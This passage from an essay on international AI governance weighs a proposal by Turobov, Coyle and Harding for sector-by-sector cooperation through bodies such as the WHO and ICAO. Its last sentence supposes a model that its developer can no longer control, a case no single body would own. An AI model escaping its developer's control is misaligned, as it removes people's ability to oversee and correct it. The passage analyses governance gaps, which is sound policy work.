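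Governments could also leave AI to the organisations that already deal with each use of it. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose cooperation in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare, where they expect countries to find common interests more easily. Their evidence is 714 policy documents from four international organisations, which do not show what those organisations have achieved. The approach makes sense for accidents, because the World Health Organization knows more about diagnosis than a general AI agency would, and ICAO knows more about cockpits. But a model that its developer can no longer control would not belong to any one of these fields, so each organisation could reasonably expect another to deal with it.
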